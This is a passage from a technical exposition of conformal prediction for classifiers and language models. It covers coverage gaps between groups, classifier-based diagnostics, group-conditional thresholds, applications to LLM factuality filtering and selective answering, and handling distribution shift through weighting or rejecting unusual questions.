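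Accuracy on the photographs barely predicted which classes would have low coverage on the drawings, with a correlation of only 0.14 for CLIP. Larger models also had low coverage on some classes. The most accurate one labelled 73% of the drawings correctly, but its coverage was below 70% on 11% of the classes.

The move from photographs to drawings breaks exchangeability, so the overall guarantee doesn't apply to these results. But there was also a gap on new photographs, where the guarantee does apply, and the worst class had coverage of about 20%. If true coverage were 90% in every class, the lowest measured coverage among the 1,000 classes would usually be between 64% and 68%, given roughly 25 test photographs per class.

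These results show that coverage can differ greatly between classes in ways an overall figure doesn't reveal, but they can't be used to predict the size of the gaps for language models. The results are also grouped by the image's true label, which a user doesn't know. Grouping this way can produce differences in coverage even for ideal sets, but it is unlikely to explain the classes with no coverage at all, because in those classes the model typically ranked several wrong labels above the true one.

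### Coverage by set size

Checking coverage by set size is useful because the user always sees the size. The check measures how often sets of each size contain the correct answer.

Kumar and colleagues found that coverage was close to 90% at every set size for most of their subjects, including sets with a single option. Coverage was less even in Mariya's results. With rescaled probabilities and a 90% target, Qwen2.5-7B's one-option sets were correct 86.7% of the time in English and 78.1% in Arabic.

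Sets that contain every option are uninformative but can't miss, so they raised average coverage to the target even though the sets that narrowed down the answer fell short of it. In English, 23% of the sets had one option and 25% had all four. For overall coverage to be 90.5%, the sets in between must have contained the correct answer about 88% of the time. In Arabic, 5% of the sets had one option, 40% had every option, and the rest must have had coverage of about 84%.

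A threshold that works for a group as a whole can still fail for the group's one-answer sets. In a second task, Yao and colleagues asked gpt-6-luna how two sentences were related and gave each language its own threshold. Average coverage in each language was at least 90%, but in Urdu 24% of the one-answer sets omitted the correct answer.

Equal coverage at every set size doesn't rule out gaps between other groups. If all sets have the same size, comparing coverage by set size leaves only one group, so it can't detect any gaps.

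### Using a classifier to find gaps

All the checks above require someone to choose the groups. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* by training a classifier to predict from the input whether the set will contain the correct answer. If coverage is 90% for every input, no classifier can do better on average than always predicting 90%. A classifier that does better on new data therefore shows that coverage differs from 90% for some inputs.

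The method needs test questions with known answers. Let Z be 1 if the set for a question contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The procedure is:

1. Split the test questions into, for example, five parts.
2. For each part, train a classifier on the other four to estimate h(X), the probability that the set for question X contains the correct answer.
3. Compare the predictions with the results on the part that the classifier did not see, and combine the five parts.

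The version that Braun and colleagues recommend uses only whether h(X) is above or below the target coverage:

$$\widehat D=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\operatorname{sign}\big(h(X_i)-(1-\alpha)\big)\,\big(Z_i-(1-\alpha)\big),$$

where m is the number of test questions. With a perfect classifier, this estimates the average absolute distance between an input's coverage and the target.

In the example, coverage is 95% for easy inputs and 70% for hard ones. A classifier that recognises the hard inputs gives an expected result of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08, so coverage is 8 percentage points from the target on average. The standard error is about 1.3 points with 500 test questions, which makes the gap easy to detect, and about 4 points with 50.

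A weaker classifier gives a lower expected value, so the method tends to underestimate the gaps. A clearly positive result is evidence of unequal coverage, but a result near zero may only mean that the classifier couldn't recognise the difficult inputs. One can also split the formula into a part for coverage above the target and a part for coverage below it.

Braun and colleagues compared this measure with older ones on artificial data with eight features, only one of which affected coverage. Coverage differed from the target by 9.8 points on average, and their method estimated 9.1 points from 1,500 test cases. For ideal sets, with equal coverage everywhere, it estimated −0.5 points, which differs from zero only because of noise.

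The older measures did worse. Grouping the inputs by similarity gave average gaps of 1.6 points for the faulty sets and 1.4 for the ideal ones, too close to distinguish them. A search for the worst slice of the data found coverage of 74% for the faulty sets but also only 79% for the ideal ones, because selecting the worst group biases its measured coverage downward. Grouping by the true outcome also wrongly indicated a fault in the ideal sets. Checks based on set size missed the fault because all the faulty sets were the same size.

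These experiments used tabular data, not text. For text, Braun and colleagues suggest a strong text classifier or a standard classifier applied to a numerical representation of each input. With only a few hundred labelled questions, it is probably better to start with a few features, such as subject, language, question length and answer-set size, because the classifier has less to learn.

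## Controlling miscoverage within groups of inputs

A system can meet an overall bound while often omitting the correct answer for some inputs, as long as it rarely does so for others. Without assumptions about the distribution, no useful method can guarantee the same bound for every input, or even for every large group of inputs. Several methods can guarantee it for groups that the user names before calibration, but they need more labelled questions and make some answer sets larger.

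### Why no method can cover every input

The strongest requirement is that, for every input x and every distribution of questions and answers,

$$P(Y \notin C(X)\mid X=x)\le\alpha.$$

A stricter requirement is that the miscoverage bound hold at every input, with the probability still averaged over calibration sets. Vladimir Vovk (2012) and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman (2014) proved that only useless sets can meet this requirement. In Barber and colleagues' restatement for numerical answers, the expected length of the prediction set must be infinite at almost every input, except those with a positive probability of recurring exactly.

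The proof compares the real data distribution with an altered one. Take an input x that has almost no chance of appearing in the calibration set, and any answer y. The altered distribution is the same except that y is always the correct answer in a tiny neighbourhood of x. The calibration set almost certainly contains nothing from that neighbourhood, so it looks the same under both distributions, and the method treats x the same way. Under the altered distribution, the set for x must contain y with probability at least 1 − α to meet the requirement, so it must also do so under the real one. Since y could be any answer, each possible answer must be in the set for x with probability at least 1 − α.

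With four options and α = 0.1, the sets would contain at least 3.6 options on average. A method that ignores the question can match this size by returning all four options with probability 0.9 and an empty set otherwise. It has exactly 90% coverage for every input, but its sets give no information about the answer.

### Every group above a minimum size

A weaker requirement is that miscoverage be at most α in every group that contains at least a fraction π of the inputs. An overall miscoverage target of απ is enough to meet it, by the earlier arithmetic for a single group. For α = 0.1 and π = 0.1, this target is 1%.

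Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. Let L(t) be the smallest average set size that keeps overall miscoverage at or below t, for someone who knows the distribution exactly. If no single input has positive probability, any method that meets the weaker requirement for every distribution has an average set size of at least

$$\min_{0\le c\le 1}\;\frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\;L(c\,\alpha\,\pi).$$

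The fraction is at least 1 − α, and L(cαπ) is at least L(απ). For α = 0.1, the sets must therefore be at least 90% as large as the smallest sets that meet an overall target of απ.

A small example shows why the requirement is demanding. Suppose the questions come from a pool of 1,000, each with one correct answer, and the sets omit the correct answer for 30 of them. Those 30 and any 70 others form a group that makes up 10% of the pool and has 30% miscoverage. The requirement covers this group even though nobody could have described it in advance. To keep miscoverage at or below 10% in every group of this size, the sets can omit the correct answer for at most 10 of the 1,000 questions, or 1% overall. If the pool is much larger than the calibration set, calibration data can't distinguish the pool from a distribution in which no question repeats, so the same limit applies to such distributions.

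Guaranteeing a small average gap for every distribution also requires large answer sets. Let m(x) be the miscoverage at input x, and suppose a method keeps the average excess of m(x) over α to at most ε for every distribution, counting the excess as zero where m(x) is below α. Even if all of this excess fell in one group with share π of the inputs, the group's miscoverage would be at most α + ε/π. For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, this is 30% for every group with a tenth of the inputs. The lower bound then applies with 0.3 in place of α, so the sets must be at least 70% as large as those for an overall target of 3%. A classifier can still estimate the average gap on test data, as Braun and colleagues do.

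Restricting the groups can avoid the lower bound above. Barber and colleagues measure how rich a collection of groups is by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs from which the groups can pick out every subset. If the groups can pick out every subset of almost any 2n+2 inputs, where n is the number of calibration examples, the lower bound still applies to methods whose guarantee needs only exchangeability. If the VC dimension is far below πn/(log n)², a method can come close to the best sets of its kind.

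For example, one might want coverage among all questions similar to a given one, where similarity is measured by the distance between lists of 768 numbers that represent the questions' meanings. These groups are balls in 768 dimensions and have a VC dimension of 769, so the lower bound applies with 383 or fewer calibration questions. A list of 20 named groups has a VC dimension of at most 4.

### Whether the results apply to prompts

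Strictly speaking, these theorems don't cover text. They exempt or exclude inputs that have positive probability, and because prompts are discrete, every prompt that can occur is such an input. The exemption exists because an input that recurs can appear in the calibration set. If one prompt makes up 2% of requests, 1,000 calibration questions will contain about 20 copies of it, which is enough to set a separate threshold for that prompt.

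The exemption helps only with very common prompts, and most prompts are far rarer. Suppose a prompt has probability q, and two worlds differ only in its correct answer. A calibration set of n questions can differ between the two worlds only if it contains the prompt, which happens with probability at most nq. The answer set must therefore include each possible answer with probability at least 1 − α − nq. For a one-in-a-million prompt, 1,000 calibration questions and α = 0.1, this is 89.9%, almost the same as the 90% for an input that never repeats.

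Requiring coverage for each question separately is also odd when the correct answer never varies, as in a quiz. Once the threshold and the model's output are fixed, the answer set either contains the correct answer or doesn't. A 90% guarantee for each question would require that, for every question, 90% of calibration sets lead to an answer set containing the correct answer, so there could be no question that the system reliably gets wrong.

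Barber and colleagues note that conditional coverage becomes possible in the limit of unlimited data if we assume the distribution changes smoothly with the input. This assumption is risky for text because changing one word of a question, such as "first" to "second", can change both its answer and its difficulty.

### A separate threshold for each group

If the groups don't overlap, the simplest method is to calibrate each one on its own questions. Vovk and colleagues introduced this method, called Mondrian conformal prediction, in 2003. The threshold for a group with n_g calibration questions is the score of rank ⌈(n_g+1)(1−α)⌉ among those questions. The rank argument then applies within each group, so miscoverage is at most α in every group.

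In the earlier example with easy and hard inputs, the threshold for hard inputs rises from 0.78 to about 0.93 and the threshold for easy inputs falls, so both groups have about 90% coverage.

If the guarantee holds within every group, it holds overall, whatever the mix of groups, provided that the questions within each group remain exchangeable with that group's calibration questions. The calibration set therefore doesn't need the same mix as the questions in use. If a group makes up 2% of questions, a user who can search for that group can label 100 of its questions directly instead of labeling about 5,000 random questions to get that many.

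Each group needs enough questions of its own, and the table shows how many for α = 0.1. The last two rows use the Clopper–Pearson bound and divide the 5% chance of failure equally among the groups.

| Guarantee | Fewest calibration questions per group | Misses allowed with 100 questions per group |
|---|---|---|
| On average over calibration sets | 9 | 9 |
| 95% confidence for one group | 29 | 4 |
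| 95% confidence for all of 20 groups | 57 | 2 |
| 95% confidence for all of 51 groups | 66 | 1 |

A group with fewer than nine questions gets an infinite threshold, so its sets contain every option.

When candidates come from sampling, each group also has its own sampling failure rate. A pooled threshold can hide a high rate in one group because lower rates in other groups may offset it. If failed questions are given infinite scores, calibrating each group separately reveals the high rate, because that group's threshold becomes infinite.

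### Groups that overlap

A question can be about law, in Swahili and longer than 200 words. Separate thresholds would need a group for each combination of features, and many combinations would have almost no calibration questions. The alternative is to build the threshold from one term for each group that the question belongs to:

$$g_\beta(x)=\sum_{G}\beta_G\,\mathbf 1\{x\in G\}.$$

Here the indicator is 1 if x belongs to group G and 0 otherwise. Quantile regression chooses the coefficients β_G by minimising the total of a lopsided penalty, the pinball loss:

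$$\min_\beta\;\sum_i \rho\big(S_i-g_\beta(X_i)\big),\qquad \rho(u)=\begin{cases}(1-\alpha)\,u & u\ge 0\\ \alpha\,|u| & u<0.\end{cases}$$

A slight increase in β_G raises the threshold for every question in G. Per unit of increase, the loss falls by 1 − α for each of the group's scores above the threshold and rises by α for each score below it. At the minimum these changes cancel, so a fraction α of the group's scores are above the threshold. Each group has its own coefficient, so this holds for every group, even if the groups overlap.

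Christopher Jung and colleagues (2023) proposed fitting this regression to the calibration scores. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found that coverage could then fall far below the target, even with samples many would consider large, because the fitted thresholds follow the calibration scores more closely than new ones. They therefore include the new question in the regression. Its correct answer is unknown, so the method tries each candidate's score in turn, refits the regression, and keeps the candidate if its score is no higher than the refitted threshold. With a single group containing every question, this reduces to ordinary split conformal prediction.

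For independent questions from one distribution, Gibbs and colleagues prove that the coverage within every group G in the list satisfies

$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P(\text{covered}\mid X\in G)\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{K}{(n+1)\,P(X\in G)},$$

where K is the number of groups. The upper limit exceeds the target because the fitted threshold passes exactly through some of the scores, and these count as covered. A randomised version gives exactly 1 − α. With 20 equal groups and 10,000 calibration questions, the upper limit is 4 points above the target. Separate thresholds for the same groups would exceed the target by at most 0.2 points, so they are the better choice when groups don't overlap.

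#### An example with two groups

Suppose every question is about law, or long, or both. The scores of the correct answers are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 for questions that are only about law, from 0 to 0.7 for those that are only long, and from 0 to 1 for those that are both. With plenty of data and α = 0.1, quantile regression gives coefficients of 0.425 for law and 0.595 for length.

The table compares this with two alternatives. One adds a third group containing all questions. The other is a rule by Barber and colleagues, which computes a threshold for each group and uses the loosest one that applies to the question, here 0.70 for every question.

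| Questions | Share | Coverage, two groups | Coverage, with a group of all questions | Coverage, loosest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law only | 40% | 85% | 90% | 100% |
| Long only | 40% | 85% | 90% | 100% |
| Both | 20% | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| All law questions | 60% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| All long questions | 60% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| All questions | 100% | 88% | 90% | 94% |

All three rules give 90% coverage for law questions and for long questions, but coverage for long law questions ranges from 70% to 100%. A guarantee for two groups doesn't extend to their overlap unless the overlap is in the list of groups. The first rule also misses the overall target, because the overlap counts towards both groups. The list should therefore include the group of all questions.

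In this example, adding that group happens to give each of the three kinds of question its own threshold. If some questions were neither long nor about law, three coefficients would have to set the thresholds for four kinds of question, and coverage in the overlap could again be off target.

### Groups that depend on the answer

Some users want the guarantee to hold separately for each correct answer, for example among all requests whose correct answer is "set an alarm". The system doesn't know the correct answer to a new request, but it can apply a different threshold to each candidate. To decide whether to include "set an alarm" in the set, it uses a threshold computed from the calibration requests whose correct answer was "set an alarm". If that is also the correct answer to the new request, the threshold comes from requests in the same group, so the rank argument limits miscoverage within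 that group to α.

Every answer then needs its own calibration questions. At α = 0.1, a voice assistant with 59 possible intents needs at least 531 calibration requests, nine for each intent. Free-text answers rarely repeat, but a system could group them by type, such as dates, people and places, because it can determine the type of each candidate. If such groups overlap, the quantile regression can use features of the question and the candidate together.

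This kind of guarantee protects people whose requests have an unusual correct answer, but someone who receives a particular set can't learn from the guarantee how reliable that set is.

### Named groups and stated confidence

These methods were first used on language models to limit false claims in long answers. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) replaced Mohri and Hashimoto's single threshold for deleting claims with thresholds fitted by the augmented quantile regression. They prove that this achieves the chosen error probability within each group, on average over calibration sets, if the examples are exchangeable and deleting claims never increases the loss.

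In one experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote biographies of 8,516 people who have Wikipedia pages. A filtered biography passed if it contained at most three false claims. The people were divided into five groups by their page views in one month, from fewer than 100 to over a million. Over 200 random splits, each with 5,890 biographies for calibration, the grouped method kept the error rate close to the target in every group, while the error rate with a single threshold varied between groups. The grouped method kept more claims about frequently viewed people and fewer about obscure ones. Its guarantee applies to these five groups, and guaranteeing coverage within a profession or country would require adding those groups.

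Cherian and colleagues also let the error target vary with the question. With the target fixed at 10%, filtering answers to medical questions kept an average of only 24% of the claims, or 39% after they improved the score. They therefore trained a function on separate data to choose a target for each question that would preserve at least 70% of the claims. The system reports the chosen probability along with the answer. For a question about shingles vaccination, filtering with a 90% guarantee removed nearly everything, whereas filtering with a 63% guarantee kept almost the whole answer.

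These reported probabilities need their own guarantee. Cherian and colleagues provide one by treating each range of reported probabilities as a group. Among answers reported as 70% to 75% reliable, for example, the share that pass matches the average reported probability. They prove this property, and it also held in tests on 500 questions over 100 random splits, where the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%. In this experiment, the method conditioned on the reported probability and on features such as question length, but not on the medical subject. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether the claims agreed with the reference answers, so its mistakes affect the guarantee.

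The same idea could cap the size of prediction sets. A system could return at most three answers to every question and report lower coverage for harder questions.

### Difficulty in place of named groups

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* applies the augmented regression to sets of sampled answers, so the error it controls is miscoverage. A second model, the verifier, scores each sampled answer. The score threshold depends on features of the question and the samples. On GSM8K, the main feature is T, the average verifier score of the first five samples, and the threshold is quadratic in T.

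The theorem for this method bounds weighted averages of miscoverage, where the weight can be any non-negative function of the same form as the threshold. With a quadratic threshold, the weight could be T², which counts hard questions more heavily. Selecting only the fifth of questions with the highest T would require a weight that jumps from 0 to 1, which a quadratic can't do. The theorem therefore doesn't bound miscoverage within the experiments' difficulty bins, and the results reported for those bins are only measurements.

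On GSM8K with a 90% target and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a single threshold covered only 56.4% of questions in the worst of five difficulty bins. The adaptive threshold covered 86.4% there and reduced the average set from 4.36 to 2.23 of the five samples. The simpler rule of returning only the sample with the highest verifier score did as well, covering 96.4% of all questions and 86.5% in the worst bin. The verifier's scores apparently rank answers to the same question well but don't compare well between questions, which would explain why a single threshold on the raw scores worked so badly.

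On TriviaQA, the feature is membership in a hard group, roughly the 7.5% of questions with the most scattered answers or the worst verifier scores. The regression includes this feature, so the theorem should apply to the group. With an 80% target, coverage in the worse-covered group rose from 65.1% to 76.3%, and the average set grew from 1.43 to 1.69 answers. A more cautious variant with slightly larger sets also reached 76.3%, which suggests that the model never produced a correct answer to that group's uncovered questions.

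The theorem also has a gap when none of the sampled answers is correct, because its proof counts a set as successful whenever the question's score is below the threshold. On Flickr8k, where a model had to caption photographs, the target was 99% coverage, but keeping both sampled captions for every image gave only 97.75%, so no threshold could have reached the target. As before, the remedy is to give questions with no correct sample an infinite score.

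Two variants of the method need care:

- The version with the smallest sets cuts each set off after its best accepted answer. The theorem doesn't cover this step, and on TriviaQA it lowered overall coverage to 76.2%, against a target of 80%.
- Another version comes with a high-confidence theorem, but that theorem limits only overall miscoverage. In the tests on artificial data, δ was 0.90, so the theorem promised success for only 10% of calibration sets.

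### Rescaling the scores without naming groups

Rubashevskii and colleagues adapt the threshold to the question without a list of groups. They train a small neural network on one part of the calibration data to predict the threshold from a numerical representation of the question. They divide each score by this prediction, then use the other part of the data to set a single threshold for the rescaled scores. Rescaling makes the score distributions of hard and easy questions more similar, so one threshold suits both better.

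The theorem guarantees only overall coverage. That guarantee holds even if the network is useless, because applying a fixed rescaling to a score gives another valid score. Any improvement in coverage within groups depends on how well the network predicts, so it has to be measured.

The main experiment used long answers in eight categories, with 300 texts per category. The target was for 80% of filtered texts to contain no false claims. The table shows the results over 100 random splits. Only the last two methods use the category of each text.

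| Method | Lowest and highest category, Mistral-7B | Average distance from target, Mistral-7B | Lowest and highest category, Gemma-3-12B | Average distance from target, Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 73.3% to 85.6% | 3.6 points | 65.1% to 87.7% | 6.5 points |
| Rescaled scores | 79.0% to 81.5% | 0.9 | 77.7% to 81.4% | 0.9 |
| Separate thresholds | 79.7% to 80.8% | 0.3 | 79.3% to 81.0% | 0.5 |
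| Method of Cherian and colleagues | 80.5% to 82.4% | 1.6 | 81.2% to 82.8% | 2.1 |

The lowest figure, 65.1% for texts about artworks, is below the target by more than six standard errors for a sample of 300 texts, so the gap under a single threshold is real. Rescaling removed most of this gap without using the categories. The separate thresholds came close to the target, but this is less informative because random splits within a category guarantee that result on average.

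The method of Cherian and colleagues always exceeded the target coverage, and for Gemma it deleted more claims in every category than separate thresholds did. This pattern is unsurprising, because with eight equal groups and about 1,000 calibration texts, the upper limit of Gibbs and colleagues allows coverage to exceed the target by about 6 percentage points.

Rescaling changed which texts lost claims but had little effect on how many claims were kept. For Mistral, an average of 3.73 claims per text remained, compared with 3.66 under the single threshold. Both methods deleted over 80% of the claims. Coverage varied more between splits with rescaling, typically by 5 or 6 points within a category instead of 3 or 4, because the network depends on the data.

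The method also works for multiple-choice questions. With one threshold for 16 MMLU subjects, Llama-2-7B's answer sets contained the correct answer more often than the target rate in professional medicine and less often in clinical knowledge. Rescaling brought coverage in each subject closer to the target.

### Errors among the questions a system answers

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* concerns systems that give a single answer or decline. Its method limits the error rate among answered questions, so its results do not directly apply to miscoverage. The groups form a hierarchy, for example all questions, then subjects, then difficulty levels within each subject. The method seeks a threshold for the model's uncertainty in each group. The system first tries the threshold of the narrowest group that contains the question. If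 that threshold rejects the question, or if none is valid, the system tries the next wider group.

This fallback weakens the guarantee for a narrow group. A wider group's threshold applies only to questions left unanswered under the narrower groups' thresholds, and its bound limits the average error rate over all of these questions. A hard question that the "hard" threshold rejects can still be answered under the threshold for all questions. The error rate among all answered hard questions can therefore exceed the target even if every bound in the hierarchy holds.

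The proof also has a gap, because it doesn't correct for testing 100 thresholds in each group. The method takes the loosest threshold that passes a Clopper–Pearson test. The error rate among answered questions can rise or fall as the threshold changes, so each test is a separate chance of a false pass. The method does divide δ by the number of groups. With five groups, δ = 0.05 and a 10% error target, a group needs at least 44 answered calibration questions to pass, even with no errors. Dividing by the 100 thresholds as well would raise this to 88. Both figures are above the experiments' minimum group size of 30.

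The main test used 1,172 school science questions, half of them for calibration, and divided them into three difficulty levels by the model's confidence. With Qwen3-4B and a single threshold, the measured error rate exceeded 10% in 11% of 500 random splits. With the hierarchy, it exceeded 10% in none of them, but the share of questions answered fell from 85% to 48%. For Llama-3.1-8B, that share fell from 70% to 48%.

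Nearly all of the protection comes from answering fewer questions. In five of six comparisons, a single threshold that answered the same share of questions as the hierarchy had almost the same rate of violations in its worst groups. On the harder MMLU-Pro questions, two of the three models answered almost no questions, and the third, Llama, answered 2.7%.

The table summarises what each of the four language-model methods guarantees for subgroups.

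| Method | Error it limits | What it conditions on | Subgroup claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherian and colleagues | Too many false claims in a filtered text | Groups and features in the regression, including the reported probability | Proved, on average over calibration sets |
| Conditional Factuality Control | No correct answer in the set | Weighted averages over the chosen features | Proved only if sampling failures can't pass as successes; difficulty bins on GSM8K and Flickr8k only measured |
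| Rubashevskii and colleagues | A false claim in a filtered text, or a correct option left out | Nothing; the guarantee is overall | Only measured |
| Hierarchical group control | Wrong answers among the questions answered | Questions in a group that no narrower group has answered | Proof incomplete because it ignores the choice among 100 thresholds; measured |

### Set size and the choice of groups

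Equalising coverage can make the average set larger or smaller. The average set grows if the score is LAC and the model's probabilities are exactly right, because a single threshold then gives the smallest average set for a given overall coverage. If the scores aren't comparable between groups, separate thresholds can correct this and make the average set smaller. Conditional Factuality Control proves that adapting the threshold shrinks the average set under certain assumptions about how the scores depend on difficulty. In its experiments, the sets shrank on GSM8K and grew on TriviaQA.

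With equal coverage, the groups where the model is weakest get the larger answer sets. Equal coverage may still be unfair to people in those groups, since a long list of candidates may not help them much.

The proof needs exchangeability, so the user must choose the groups without looking at the scores of the calibration questions. Finding the worst-covered group in the calibration data and then setting its threshold from the same data breaks exchangeability. The search for poorly covered groups should use separate questions.

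If a classifier assigns the groups, the guarantee applies to the questions it labels as medical, for example, not to all medical questions. The same limit applies to Azizi's classifier, which predicts whether a question will have a correct sample.

Small groups should usually be merged with similar ones, even though merging hides differences between them. Large groups can also hide differences, as the one-answer sets in Urdu did in tests by Yao and colleagues.

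Separate thresholds are the best choice for a few groups that don't overlap and have at least 100 calibration questions each, because they have the simplest proof and the tightest limits. The augmented regression is worth its extra complexity when groups overlap. Rescaling can be combined with either method, because its network is trained on separate data and only changes the score. The thresholds then guarantee coverage for the named groups, and the rescaling may reduce the differences within them.

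## When the questions in use differ from the calibration questions

The rank argument requires the new question to be exchangeable with the calibration questions. Several ordinary changes can break this condition once a system is in use, and then the bound no longer applies.

### Changes that break exchangeability

Users may ask about a topic that the calibration set left out. When Kumar and colleagues applied a threshold calibrated on computer science questions to business ethics questions, coverage fell to about 83%. The topics may also stay the same while the proportion of questions on each one changes, for example when a tool built for doctors becomes popular with medical students.

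Even if the questions stay the same, a new prompt, decoding setting or model can change the scores by altering how strongly the output favours the correct answer. Suppose the score is one minus the share of sampled answers that are correct. If more random sampling lowers this share from 90% to 60% on a typical question, the correct answer's score rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and the old threshold removes it more often. Running the calibration questions through the changed system and recomputing the threshold fixes this. The reference answers are still valid, so nobody has to label new questions. But someone has to notice the change, which can be easy to miss because a provider can replace a model without changing its name.

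Calibration questions from a public benchmark may have appeared in the model's training data. Suppose the model has memorised 300 of 1,000 calibration questions and gives their correct answers the best possible scores. With a 10% miscoverage target, the threshold allows about 100 misses, all of them on the other 700 questions. New questions resemble those 700, so their miscoverage is about 14%. Random splits of the benchmark can't reveal this, because both halves contain memorised questions. The only remedy is to calibrate on questions the model has not seen.

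### A changed mix of questions

In the earlier example, the prediction sets omit the correct answer for 5% of easy inputs and 30% of hard ones. If the share of hard inputs rises from 20% to 50% and these two rates stay fixed, overall miscoverage rises from 10% to 17.5%. With fixed rates, overall miscoverage must be between 5% and 30% for any mix, and anyone who can count the hard inputs can calculate it without new labels. Calibrating a separate threshold for each group would have kept overall miscoverage at 10% whatever the mix.

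### Weighting the calibration questions

If the groups are not known in advance, or there are too many of them, weighting the calibration questions can make them resemble the questions in use. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives each calibration question a weight w(x), equal to its probability in use divided by its probability in calibration. In the example, the weight is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a hard question and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for an easy one. Only the ratio between weights matters, so 4 and 1 work equally well.

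For a new question x, calibration score i receives the share

$$p_i=\frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(X_j)+w(x)},$$

and the remaining share, w(x) divided by the same total, goes to an infinite score that stands in for the new question. The threshold is the weighted quantile, meaning the smallest score at which the shares of all scores up to and including it add up to at least 1 − α. With equal weights, this is the ordinary rank rule.

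Suppose that, of the 19 questions in the worked example, those scoring 0.36, 0.63, 0.78 and 0.93 were hard and have weight 4, and the other 15 were easy and have weight 1. The calibration weights add up to 15 + 4 × 4 = 31. For a new easy question the total is 32, so the scores up to the threshold must have a combined weight of at least 0.9 × 32 = 28.8. The scores up to 0.78 have a combined weight of only 27, so the threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.93. For a new hard question the total is 35 and the required weight is 31.5, which is more than the calibration total of 31. The threshold is therefore infinite, and the set contains every option.

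The proof adapts the rank argument. Suppose we know the n+1 questions and their scores but not which question is the new one. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one. When the questions in use differ from the calibration questions, the probabilities are instead proportional to the weights, so the new score exceeds the weighted quantile with probability at most α.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on predictions of aircraft wing noise, with a 90% target and 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without a shift and 82.2% after they changed the mix of test cases. With the true weights, coverage returned to 90.8%, but it varied more between splits because a few heavily weighted examples determine much of the threshold. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of this loss of precision. For 1,000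 calibration questions, 200 of them hard, the weights above give an effective sample size of 640.

The method requires that only the mix of questions changes. For a given question, the distribution of correct answers and scores must stay the same, which rules out a new model or prompt. Every kind of question in use must also have some chance of appearing in the calibration data, because weighting cannot correct for a topic that the calibration data never includes.

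### Why the weights are hard to estimate for text

In practice the weights are unknown. A standard way to estimate them is to train a classifier to distinguish calibration questions from questions in use, which doesn't require the correct answers. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each, a question that it classifies as in use with probability r gets the weight r/(1−r).

A strong classifier trained to tell the calibration questions from the new ones may separate them almost perfectly, because two collections of questions usually differ in length, formatting and phrasing as well as in subject. The calibration questions then get weights close to zero, a new question gets a very large weight, and the threshold is infinite. A weaker classifier avoids this but may miss the differences that affect miscoverage. Sorting the questions into a few broad groups may miss them too, since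 the mix of questions can also change within a group.

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that estimating the weights can make a guarantee much harder to obtain. Its procedure is for systems that answer some questions and decline others. The procedure certifies a threshold if it can establish with 95% confidence that few of the returned answers are wrong and that the system answers enough of the questions. In 1,024 synthetic settings, a version with the exact weights certified a threshold in 583, and a version that estimated the weights did so in 8. In one setting, the version with estimated weights needed 64 times as much data to certify reliably. The two versions also differ in other respects, so this factor overstates the effect of estimating the weights.

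Liu and colleagues prove that when only an upper limit on the weights is known, there are targets for which every valid procedure refuses at least half the time in some setting where those targets are achievable, however much data it has.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), also by Barber and colleagues, bounds the damage without assuming that the shift is of a particular kind. The user fixes a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration question in advance, and the new question has a weight of 1. The threshold is again a weighted quantile. The result, which *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes out in terms of coverage, is a limit on miscoverage:

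$$P(\text{miss})\le\alpha+\frac{w_1d_1+\dots+w_nd_n}{1+w_1+\dots+w_n}.$$

Here dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of all the examples changes if calibration example i and the new example swap places. It is the total variation distance between the original and swapped distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability of any single event. If the examples are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the bound reduces to the usual one.

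For the shift from 20% to 50% hard inputs, each distance is 0.3. With equal weights, the theorem's upper bound on miscoverage is about 40%, but the actual miscoverage is 17.5%. The bound is loose because it must hold even for the worst possible difference between the groups, such as sets that always omit the correct answer for hard inputs and never for easy ones.

The bound is more useful for choosing weights when some calibration questions are more relevant than others. Suppose half of 1,000 calibration questions are recent and have a distance of zero, while the other half are old and have a distance of 0.2. With equal weights, coverage could fall by up to 10 percentage points. Giving the old questions a weight of 0.1 reduces the maximum loss to 1.8 points. But the distances are unknown in practice, so anyone who relies on the bound assumes that the heavily weighted questions have small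 distances.

### Rejecting unusual questions

Instead of adjusting the threshold, a system can try to recognise questions that don't belong with the calibration data and decline to answer them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, do this with a significance test. They measure the model's uncertainty u on each question by the entropy of its answer probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. A new question gets the p-value

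$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:u_i\ge u_{n+1}\}}{n+1}.$$

If 4 of 99 calibration questions are at least as uncertain as a new question, the new question's p-value is 0.05. The system declines the question if the p-value is at or below a significance level δ. If questions are exchangeable, it declines at most a fraction δ of them.

A stricter version, SConU-Pro, counts only those calibration questions whose own prediction sets, calibrated on the others, contain the correct answer. This version can decline more than a fraction δ of exchangeable questions, contrary to what Wang and colleagues argue, because leaving questions out of the count lowers the p-value. Suppose δ and α are both 0.28 and the sets omit the correct answer for the 28% of calibration questions with the highest uncertainty. Those questions no longer count, so the system declines about 56% of exchangeable questions.

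#### What the test achieved

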